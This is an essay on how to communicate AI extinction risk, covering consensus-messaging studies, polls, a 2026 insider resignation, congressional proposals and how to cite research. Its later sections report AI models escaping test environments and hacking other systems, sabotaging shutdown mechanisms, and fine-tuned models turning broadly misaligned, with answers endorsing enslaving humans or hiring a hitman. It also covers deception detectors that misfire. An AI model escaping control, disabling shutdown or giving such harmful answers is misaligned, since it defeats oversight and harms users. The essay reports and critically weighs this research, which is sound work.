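The broadest test so far is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), with 10,527 participants. Before reading anything, they guessed on average that about 85% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, 12 points too low. One group then read a message giving the actual figure, 97%, and another read an unrelated control message. The table shows how the groups differed afterwards, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The last column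 gives the percentage of the control group that the average reader of the 97% message would exceed, where 50% means no effect.

| Outcome | Difference | Share of control group exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

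The effect shrinks to almost nothing by the bottom of the table, and for support for action the evidence leaned slightly towards no effect. Two earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found similar effects of 0.56 on perceived agreement and 0.09 to 0.12 on people's own beliefs and worry. One of them, which also covered other kinds of climate message, found no effect on support for action.

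These results come from reading one short message once, and repeating such a message to millions of people costs very little. The message did not backfire among right-leaning participants or those who distrusted climate scientists. Both groups corrected their estimates more than others did, mainly because their first guesses were further from 97%. But the researchers recruited largely through social media, and 68% of the participants had a university degree, so the exact figures may not hold for whole populations.

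### When experts disagree and the claim is a probability

The climate message works by correcting an underestimate. People guess that 85% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, read that 97% do, and raise their estimate. Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI experts the public believes are worried about extinction, so a campaigner can't tell whether the true share is higher or lower than people think. Brauner and colleagues found that the public was more worried about AI in general than experts were. If people assume that experts share their fears, an accurate message could make them think fewer experts are worried.

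The size of the majority may also matter. A third group in the 27-country test read the 97% message plus a sentence saying that 88% of surveyed experts consider climate change a crisis. The added sentence did not further increase belief in a crisis, worry or support for action. Participants had already guessed about 84%, so they had little to learn. The researchers also suggest that 88% may not be high enough to convince people, since earlier studies found that even a little perceived dissent among scientists weakens the message.

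No figure for AI extinction risk comes close to 88%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and an opponent can point out that 62% did not. Campaigners can cite majorities if they leave out probabilities, such as the 70% in the same survey who wanted AI safety research to get higher priority, or the more than three-quarters of experts surveyed by Field who thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These figures also have the advantage of addressing what to do, but whether they would persuade anyone is untested.

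Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI risk than climate change is, because scientists are divided on both. In an experiment with 1,634 Americans, some participants read that 65% of scientists favor expanding nuclear power, while others read the figure for one of the political parties. The scientists' figure raised estimates of agreement by about nine points more than the parties' figures did. Its effect on attitudes is unclear. In one analysis, people whose estimates rose viewed nuclear power more favorably, but in another, the rise caused by the message was associated with less favorable views. Every participant read some figure, so the experiment does not show what people would have thought without one.

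A probability is also harder to pass on than the number of experts who hold a view. "The median researcher says 5%" is easy to mishear as "5% of researchers believe it". A listener who hears it correctly learns that the typical expert thinks the disaster probably won't happen, and must still work out that a 5% chance of everyone dying is intolerable. PauseAI supplies that step with its question about boarding a plane.

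Agreement may persuade partly by making experts seem competent. *Learning from and about scientists*, an experiment with 2,545 Americans, estimates that up to about 40% of a climate consensus message's effect on belief came through a better opinion of climate scientists, especially of their skill. If people infer skill from agreement, public disagreement among AI researchers could suggest that none of them knows the answer. PsyPost reported that researchers at Cambridge and Oxford found that brief exposure to misinformation weakened trust in climate science and sometimes reduced willingness to act, even though there is little dissent in the field. AI researchers do disagree, so an opponent could point to their disagreement without using misinformation.

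Consensus messages can also be used to build support for AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments with consensus messages about AI that benefits society. The messages raised perceived agreement, which was associated with more favorable beliefs and more hope, and these in turn with more support for AI research. The effects were indirect, so the critics' objection to the gateway model applies here too. But the early steps of the model do seem to work for AI, at least when the message is positive.

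### Why some people reject the 2023 statement

Rethink Priorities asked people who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement to explain why. In its earlier survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For the new study, it recruited 1,101 Americans through Prolific, 342 of whom disagreed. The researchers sorted those people's comments by theme, and one comment could fall under several.

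| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

Many comments in the largest group were about the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. These respondents took the statement as a claim that AI is just as serious, and disagreed. Some of them might still support measures to reduce the risk, so campaigners may do better to leave the comparison out.

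Respondents often named climate change as a problem that mattered more. Younger respondents were more likely than older ones to put other problems first (43% to 28%), but Rethink Priorities had not planned that comparison and wants it confirmed in a larger sample.

People who said "not yet" often wrote as though a danger that does not exist today needs no preparation. More signatures would not change their minds, because they were not disputing what the experts believe. They need an argument about how fast AI is improving and how long precautions take to put in place. Fewer people may give this answer now, because AI has advanced a lot since these comments were written in 2023.

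Only about ten of the 342 people mentioned science fiction, though campaigners often worry about sounding like it. Rethink Priorities cautions that people do not always know their own reasons and may give ones they thought of afterwards. Someone who found the idea of extinction silly could easily have written that other problems matter more.

### Whether it matters who gives the warning

For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. They trusted university AI researchers and international bodies most, followed by AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. That share was 29% among conservatives and 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, so some of the people most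 open to a warning are among the least likely to accept it from an expert.

Americans also viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general between 2023 and 2025, according to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025). The main reason was that people think AI scientists' work is causing unintended consequences. This belief may lower trust in anything AI scientists say, but it may also make people more receptive to their warnings about AI. Political ideology predicted views of AI scientists much less than views of climate scientists, so people in both parties may still listen to an AI scientist.

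People's stated trust in a messenger is a poor predictor of whether that messenger persuades them, though. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested the messenger's effect on 2,142 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to read good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist, or to a control group that read nothing. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100.

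| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Good news, change from control group | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Bad news, change from control group | −28.4 | −30.4 |

People's responses depended heavily on what the message said and hardly at all on who said it. The messenger had a statistically significant effect on only one of the many outcomes, how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it, and with so many outcomes one such result is likely by chance. The bad news was only about energy use, but it also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity in general by 10.5 points.

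The contrast between the messengers was mild, however, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority. People can also picture a power bill more easily than the end of humanity, and they may rely more on the speaker when they can't judge the claim themselves. No one seems to have published an experiment comparing the same extinction warning from a scientist, a company head and a government official. Researchers would need about 1,600 people per messenger to reliably detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, some 35 times as many as read each argument in the AI Impacts poll.

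The closest evidence on company heads is *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious. Participants in a dial test turn a dial as they listen to record their reactions moment by moment. Engagious held separate focus groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

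The conservatives may have distrusted these three men in particular, or company heads in general. One reason for suspicion, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), is that a chief executive who calls AI dangerous also implies that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps raise money.

For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Participants then found the catastrophic risks far more plausible. But Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script, and the participants were different, so the incident may not explain the whole change. The July participants had supported all six policies they heard about, such as government testing of AI systems and compulsory reporting of incidents, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.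 A campaigner who wants one of those policies made law may not need to persuade people that the experts are right about extinction.

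## Warnings from people inside AI companies

When the head of an AI company calls AI dangerous, many listeners suspect a sales pitch. They have less reason for suspicion if the speaker loses money, position or reputation by giving the warning, which makes it testimony against interest. The best-known example is Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

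### Why a costly warning should count for more

A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker gives up a lot to make it, because that deters insincere people more than sincere ones. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain AI researcher fears extinction, and then hears that researcher warn of it. If a warning brings free publicity, perhaps 40% of the researchers who fear extinction would give one, and so would 20% of the others. The listener should then be 67% confident that this warning is sincere. If the speaker would lose a job and a shareholding, perhaps 4% of the fearful researchers would give a warning and only 0.1% of the others, and the listener's confidence should rise to about 98%. These percentages are invented, but the principle holds for any numbers.

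A personal sacrifice is evidence only that the speaker is sincere. People have given away their savings because of prophecies that failed. A listener also needs some reason to think the speaker knows more than other people do, such as access to systems that outsiders haven't seen.

An insider's warning is weaker evidence if the speaker gave up little to make it, or gained something from it, such as fame or influence for a cause. One resignation is poor evidence of what most employees think, since any large company will have some pessimists, and contented staff don't announce that they are staying. If several colleagues give the same warning, they may have persuaded one another, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

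### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. On September 8, he announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and more than 150 million by September 10, according to Fortune (2026).

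Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two senior colleagues publicly backed him that night. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with its makers' intentions. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing very capable systems, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years. He also said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

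Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up shares that employees only begin to own after six. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but they would give him a motive to exaggerate only if frightening the public makes OpenAI more valuable. If his warning leads to strict regulation, it may reduce their value.

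His post combined several claims, and he was in a much better position to know some of them than others.

| Claim | How Coxon could know | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone this decade | He worked with them | Hubinger and Marks agreed in public |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | He saw part of their work | He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors |
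| AI really could kill everyone this decade | He could only forecast it | Forecasters and AI researchers disagree widely |

His complaint about the companies was narrower than many summaries of it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, rather than fake. A campaigner can quote him on what AI researchers fear, but shouldn't present him as an eyewitness to broken safety rules.

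Insiders have a small advantage in forecasting. The big companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on later models months ahead, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That helps them predict models due within months, but helps much less with predicting the end of the decade. Insiders have also been wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

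### The response in Congress

By that Friday, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats and a handful were Republicans, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). One of the Republicans, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, also a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". On television he pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

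The members of Congress disagreed on what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill to make developers build in a human-operated "kill switch". Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked for "prudent policymaking" and wrote that "we need AI to flourish". Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that Sanders also called senators to a briefing the following week on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

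The people who control the agenda were much calmer. President Trump said on Thursday that he was not concerned about AI causing human extinction. The House had only four days left in session before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centers. Solender found no sign that Johnson planned anything broader.

Coxon also failed to persuade at least one Democrat, the party's senior member on a House or Senate committee. "I think he's wrong," said the lawmaker, who spoke anonymously and added that anyone who brings "extreme predictions like that usually undermines their credibility". But the lawmaker supported a select committee on AI, because it would save their staff from having to study the subject at length. Someone briefing a lawmaker like this one may achieve more by asking for the committee than by arguing about the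 probability of extinction.

### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Many people read Hubinger's post as a blunder or as deliberate fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which could attract investors. Critics also say the biggest companies want regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't.

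Coxon lost shares, which is fairly good evidence against this charge in his own case. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they gave up less by speaking. Still, Hubinger's statement would be odd advertising, since few companies promote a product by admitting that they have no plan to keep its successors under control. Lennard (2026) also acknowledges, in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, that AI stocks fell in the days that followed. That is weak evidence, because other news moves markets too and Anthropic's shares were not yet on sale. A warning can also be both sincere and profitable, so showing that a company benefits doesn't show that its employees are lying.

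Some people who give the same warning don't work for an AI company. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. The day after Coxon's post, he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable". But he is a poor source for the exact number, because Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

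Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect*, that the industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity after years of encouraging the public to see its engineers as geniuses. He complains that journalists hardly questioned whether a junior researcher was qualified to make such a claim. "Imposed" is hard to reconcile with Ball's own history of the idea, which includes Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, published before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. But Ball is right to ask about expertise, and Coxon's sacrifice is not evidence of it.

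Lennard, writing in The Intercept, objects to extinction warnings even if they are sincere. She calls talk of existential risk a "highly convenient way to not address" the harms AI already does. She also finds the timing suspicious, because Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centers and classroom AI was growing in both parties. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against the idea that these warnings distract the public, since headlines about extinction did not make readers less worried about present harms. The experiments can't show whether politicians get distracted, but in the House that September, the Speaker scheduled a bill about data centers and not the proposals on extinction.

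A warning should be more persuasive when it goes against the speaker's own interests, but nobody seems to have tested whether this holds for warnings about AI. A researcher could show all participants the same resignation letter and tell a random half that the writer gave up shares to send it. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so someone who breaks with those leaders may seem more credible.

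### Whether public opinion moved

Several pollsters asked about extinction soon after the warnings. None seems to have asked the same question shortly before, so any before-and-after comparison has to use different polls.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an early figure from a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. The polling firm Public First ran a survey for Politico the week after Coxon resigned. A Chinese-language article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), gives the fullest breakdown of the Public First results.

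| When | Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 23–27, 2025 | Yahoo News/YouGov | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| May 29–June 3, 2026 | The Argument | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% likely |
| September 8, 2026 | | Coxon resigns | |
| September 13–15, 2026 | Politico/Public First | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 46% large or moderate, 15% small, 7% none |

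These polls are compatible with a rise, a fall or no change in the share of people who think extinction likely. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) adds the 17% to the 46% to get its headline figure. A campaigner could misuse that figure by comparing it with the 27% from early summer and claiming that fear of extinction had more than doubled. But the 63% includes everyone who called the risk moderate, and a moderate risk need not be a likely one. The share who think extinction likely must be higher than the 17% who think it almost certain, and is probably lower than 63%. The earlier 27% falls within that range.

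The two polls from before the resignation suggest how much results depend on the question asked. The share who thought AI would probably destroy humanity was 53% in one and 27% in the other, seven months later, although little had happened in between to reassure anyone. Some respondents may also agree with whatever a pollster suggests. In the Yahoo survey, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Android Central reported that 61% in the same survey thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", so at least 24% must have said both.

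Quinnipiac did repeat a question about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March 2026, 55% of Americans said it would do more harm, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In the poll published on September 30, the figure was 53%. The 11-point rise therefore came before Coxon resigned, and no similar rise followed. However, people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer about daily life.

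Other polls do suggest that worry was growing. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a survey from September 18–21. Pew's *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that Americans had become more worried about AI moving too fast. But it also found rising concern about education and the environment, especially among young adults, which a warning about extinction is unlikely to have caused.

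There is no good evidence that the warnings had a lasting effect on the public. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in late October over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but without an earlier poll on the same question, we can't tell whether opposition had changed. Coxon may have changed people's beliefs, but he did not make AI the issue they cared about most, since other problems still led Gallup's list that month.

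### Three proposals in Congress and their causes

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most capable AI systems, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones.

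- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable if their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended.

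Coxon's post probably prompted lawmakers' first statements about extinction, since many came within two days and answered him directly. It is much less certain how much the post contributed to these proposals, because many other pressures were pushing Congress in the same direction.

Officials in Washington were already nervous. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that summer that their models had escaped testing environments and gained access to real computer systems. The SAFE AI draft's rule on harm to third parties fits those incidents at least as well as it fits a warning about extinction. Campaigners had also long been active. ControlAI had been briefing lawmakers, and in April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a campaign by AI safety advocates to convince the public that superintelligence could end civilization.

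The election was another cause. Many Democrats had talked about tackling AI in 2027 if they won control of Congress, and in November they won both houses. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely, even though AI decided few races.

Earlier warnings from insiders, which are roughly comparable, did not set off a political reaction like the one in September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that Jan Leike's very similar resignation post, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million. In July 2026, after the escape of OpenAI's models, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

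Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public was ready for bad news about AI. Polls in February and March showed that opinion had turned against data centers, and 77% of respondents in a later Reuters/Ipsos survey worried about electricity prices. He also considers luck. In what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. A post that happens to get early attention can then spread much further than an identical one that does not. Cascades spread true claims as readily as false ones, so the 150 million views are not evidence that Coxon is more likely to be right than Leike was. Campaigners also have little reason to expect the next resignation to have the same effect.

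## Published papers as evidence for non-experts

Campaigners can bring a published paper to any meeting. Few lawmakers will read it, but it proves that the research exists, which matters to a listener who thinks the whole subject comes from films. The lawmaker's staff can check its claims by looking up a number or calling a professor they trust. The paper also lends the speaker some of the authority of the researchers and the journal.

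A famous journal's authority is easy to abuse, because a lawmaker who sees the journal's name can't tell whether the paper supports what the speaker just said. The main safeguard is that staff can check the paper. A speaker who hands it over invites that check, and one wrong number could discredit everything else the speaker provided.

### What each kind of publication guarantees

| Publication | What the label guarantees | What it leaves open |
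|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Named people have made the work public | Whether any outside expert has checked it |
| Peer-reviewed paper | A few experts criticized it, and editors or a conference committee accepted it | Whether the result is true, will replicate or matters outside the laboratory |
| Company report | The company stands behind it, often about systems that outsiders can't examine | Whether the company left out unflattering results, and whether anyone else could repeat the tests |
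| Official synthesis, such as the International AI Safety Report | A panel of experts weighed many studies together | Whether each of those studies is sound, and what researchers have found since |

The leading AI conferences review papers much as journals do, so a conference paper is no weaker as evidence than a journal paper. But peer review covers arguments as well as experiments, and a lawmaker can't tell from the label "peer-reviewed" alone which of the two a paper offers.

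Advocates often mix these types. Torres (2026), writing in *AI Safety Briefing* in April, urged Congress to act and listed six incidents of AI misbehavior, which he attributed to "AI companies, government-funded researchers, or peer-reviewed publications". Three of the six come from Anthropic's own reports. Anthropic was reporting against its own interest, so these incidents deserve some weight. But a lawmaker who hears "documented" may imagine an outside investigation, so the speaker should say that the company tested its own model.

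### A worked example: emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Researchers train a model to do one narrow bad thing, and it starts behaving badly in areas the training didn't cover. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the effect in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

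Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used the original GPT-4o to score each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and threw out incoherent answers. Some of the remaining answers stated that AI should enslave humans. One advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider a hitman.

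| Model | Extra training | Questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | Eight selected | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | Eight selected | 20% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 48 fixed in advance | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | Eight selected | About 50% |

The 6% figure matters as much as the 20%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team picked the eight questions afterwards because they drew out interesting behavior. Questions picked that way tend to exaggerate how common the behavior is.

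Betley and colleagues also trained three comparison models. One learned from secure code, another learned from the same insecure code but with requests that asked for the flaws, for instance for teaching, and the third learned to comply with harmful requests. None became broadly misaligned in the same way, so neither fine-tuning nor flawed code is enough by itself to cause the effect. The researchers suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the examples, since adding a flaw to someone's program without telling them is hostile, but they say that much about the cause remains unresolved.

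The finding has appeared under several of the labels in the table, first as a preprint in February 2025, then at a major conference later that year, and in *Nature* in January 2026, with new experiments. The journal's *Peer Review File* shows how much referees can disagree about a paper that is then published as "peer-reviewed". One referee recommended acceptance. Another called the training task unrealistic and the word "emergent" hype, and still had "substantial reservations" after a revision. The researchers rewrote the paper again, and *Nature* published it. In their last reply, they conceded that developers who choose their training data carefully are unlikely to encounter the effect. They said their main aim was to show how little anyone understands about what models learn from training.

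### Replications and limits

Other teams have reproduced the effect many times, with training data that includes bad medical and risky financial advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper, reports new datasets that produce it more consistently. It also reports that experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict the result.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two models, both very large, became misaligned both times. In five of the seven training runs that produced the effect, stopping early would have prevented it, with the model still learning at least 90% of the coding task. This contradicts the *Nature* paper's conclusion that stopping early was unlikely to help.

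Schreiber and Goldstein's title claims too much, however. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned on the same test, and early stopping never prevented it without losing more than a tenth of what the model was supposed to learn. They reply that the test includes questions about safety and harm, so bad medical advice partly teaches the behavior the test measures. That is reasonable, but "avoidable" still fairly describes only the insecure-code result.

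Two more preprints give reasons to distrust any single percentage. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is real, but that seemingly minor properties of the training data can switch it on or off. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight open models and 13 sets of training data. Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, it found no clear relationship between the effect and model size. The most consistent change was an increase in deception.

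The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the scoring. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different AI judges and cutoffs, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material. About 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.5% after training on toilet humor. Those rates are close to the 6% for GPT-4o, but they are weak evidence that any strange training data would produce the effect, because they come from a different and much smaller model and GPT-4o did not show the effect after training on secure code. A speaker can safely say that the effect exists, but should be vague about its size.

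### A fair account and an overstated one

A campaigner who gets three sentences with a lawmaker could use these:

Researchers trained a commercial AI model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. It did so about 20% of the time on questions the researchers had selected and 6% of the time on questions they had fixed in advance. Other teams have reproduced the effect, but its size depends heavily on the model, the training data and the scoring. The result shows that developers can't reliably predict what training will do to a model, but it doesn't show that the products people use today behave this way.

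Or these:

"Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment", a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*, reports that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to coding. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The rate of such answers varied by model and reached up to about half in the tests. A presenter can use the paper to show officials that narrow training can have broad, unintended effects, but should explain that the models were deliberately trained on insecure code and that the results don't show how often ordinary chatbots behave this way.

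Nearly everything in the second version has some basis in the research, so someone could easily write it in good faith. Some answers did call for enslaving humans, but Betley and colleagues told the referees that they deliberately avoid claiming that the models have goals. "Computer code" omits the security flaws, and the model trained on secure code stayed well behaved. "Half the time" is the rate for the most affected model on the selected questions, but the figure in the *Nature* abstract is "as many as 50% of cases", so a speaker who read only the abstract would come away with that number. Developers can also partly remedy the problem by stopping training early. Mixing in good examples can help too, since one team found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure.

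The fair version still gives a campaigner the most useful point, which is that training had an effect the developers did not foresee. This supports the second step of the argument for extinction risk, that nobody can set an AI system's goals precisely. The overstated version obscures that point with a claim about secret desires that any AI researcher the lawmaker contacts would reject. Nature Asia's summary for journalists was both plain and careful. It explained that training a model to behave badly in one task seems to reinforce bad behavior in others, and added that how this happens "remains unclear".

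Even a small framing error can mislead. Torres introduces his list of incidents as behaviors that AI systems developed "without being instructed or trained to act this way". Lower on the same page he prints a headline about an AI that learned to write buggy code and began "fantasizing about enslaving humans". Researchers had trained that model to do something harmful, though not to praise slavery, and a lawmaker who learns this later may feel tricked.

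### The objection that the tests are contrived

Skeptics often answer such papers by saying that the researchers set up an artificial situation to get the behavior they wanted. Usually they did. Whether that defeats the paper depends on what the speaker is using it to prove, and Gupta and colleagues offer a useful way to sort this out. They distinguish three claims that a test might support:

- **Behavior:** a model did a certain thing, at a certain rate, under stated conditions.
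- **Consequences:** the behavior reliably causes harm in conditions like those of real use.
- **Cause:** the behavior happens for a particular reason, such as a goal inside the model.

Even an artificial test can show that a system is capable of a behavior, so objecting that the test is contrived does little to weaken that claim. The objection succeeds against claims about consequences when nobody has shown that the test resembles real use. Crash tests are contrived too, but engineers know how a test at a given speed relates to accidents on the road. AI researchers mostly lack comparable knowledge about their tests, and Betley and colleagues warn that their questions may not predict whether a model could do harm in practice.

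Claims about why a model behaved as it did are the most vulnerable to later correction. Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2026 that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when told to allow the shutdown, and discussed this as a sign of self-preservation. According to Gupta and colleagues, Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that much of the behavior came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the assigned task. A campaigner can still say that some models disabled the mechanism, but should not say that they wanted to live. A capable system that disables its off switch is a problem whatever the reason, though a smaller one if clearer instructions would fix it.

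Papers that claim to have found deception inside a model need similar care. Gupta and colleagues tested two detectors, taken from an earlier study, that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The detectors often flagged honest material as deceptive, such as obvious sarcasm and translations of somebody else's lie.

Some campaigners think such standards are a luxury. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by asking for more evidence, and argue that if the possible harm is extinction, a false alarm does far less harm than a missed warning. Gupta and colleagues accept much of this. They think evidence about behavior alone can justify monitoring, incident reporting and outside testing, while restrictions on releasing a model require evidence of consequences. But they object to describing uncertain evidence as settled, even to support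 a sensible precaution. A lawmaker can vote for mandatory incident reporting without believing that any model has a will to survive, so campaigners don't need to claim that one does.

### Whether research moves officials

The best evidence that officials respond to research comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) describe two experiments with local governments there. In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a program for young children would raise test scores. They could then give up lottery tickets to learn what a real study had found, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, although about a quarter didn't change theirs.

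The second experiment tested whether research findings changed what mayors did. The researchers invited a random half of the 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. The presenter avoided jargon and gave everyone a printed summary. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. When researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of those whose mayors had not been invited were using reminders. Attending the session raised the likelihood of using them by about 10 percentage points. Tax officials in the invited mayors' towns also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, perhaps because the mayors had passed the summary on.

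The estimate of 10 points has a margin of error from roughly zero to 21, so the true effect could be small. The policy was also very easy to promote, since reminder letters are cheap, offend few people and bring in money. Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a plain recommendation with no research behind it would have worked equally well. The studies used in the experiment also showed that a policy works, whereas most papers on AI risk show only that a problem exists. A campaigner can reasonably hope that research will help with a modest request, such as a reporting rule, but the experiment gives little reason to expect research to win a vote for banning superintelligence.

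Officials are also poor judges of how strong a study is. The Brazilian researchers roughly calculated that a study with 11 times as many participants as another deserved about 11 times the weight, but officials gave it less than twice the weight. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found the same weakness in people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. The policymakers in the study were mostly program officers and mid-level government staff, the sort of people who brief those in charge.

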